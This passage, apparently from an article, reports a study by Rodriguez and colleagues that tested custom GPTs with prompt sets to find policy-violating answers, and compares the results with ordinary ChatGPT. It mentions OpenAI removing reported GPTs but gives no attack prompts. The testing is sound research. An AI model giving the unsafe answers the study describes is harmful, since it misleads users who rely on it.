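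OpenAI would have to run the checks, since outsiders can only report what they find. Rodriguez and colleagues emailed their evidence to OpenAI, which asked them to report each GPT separately through a public form. Two weeks later, seven of the GPTs they had reported were gone.

Removing a GPT may also prevent fewer unsafe answers than it seems to. Rodriguez and colleagues sent 688 of the prompt sets they had used on custom GPTs to ordinary ChatGPT and got the same verdict about 93% of the time. With GPT-4 as the model, 34 sets produced a violation only in the custom GPT and 14 only in ordinary ChatGPT, so configuration slightly increased violations overall. If medical GPTs follow the same pattern, the base model would also give most of the unsafe answers that a check finds, and OpenAI would have to correct them there.
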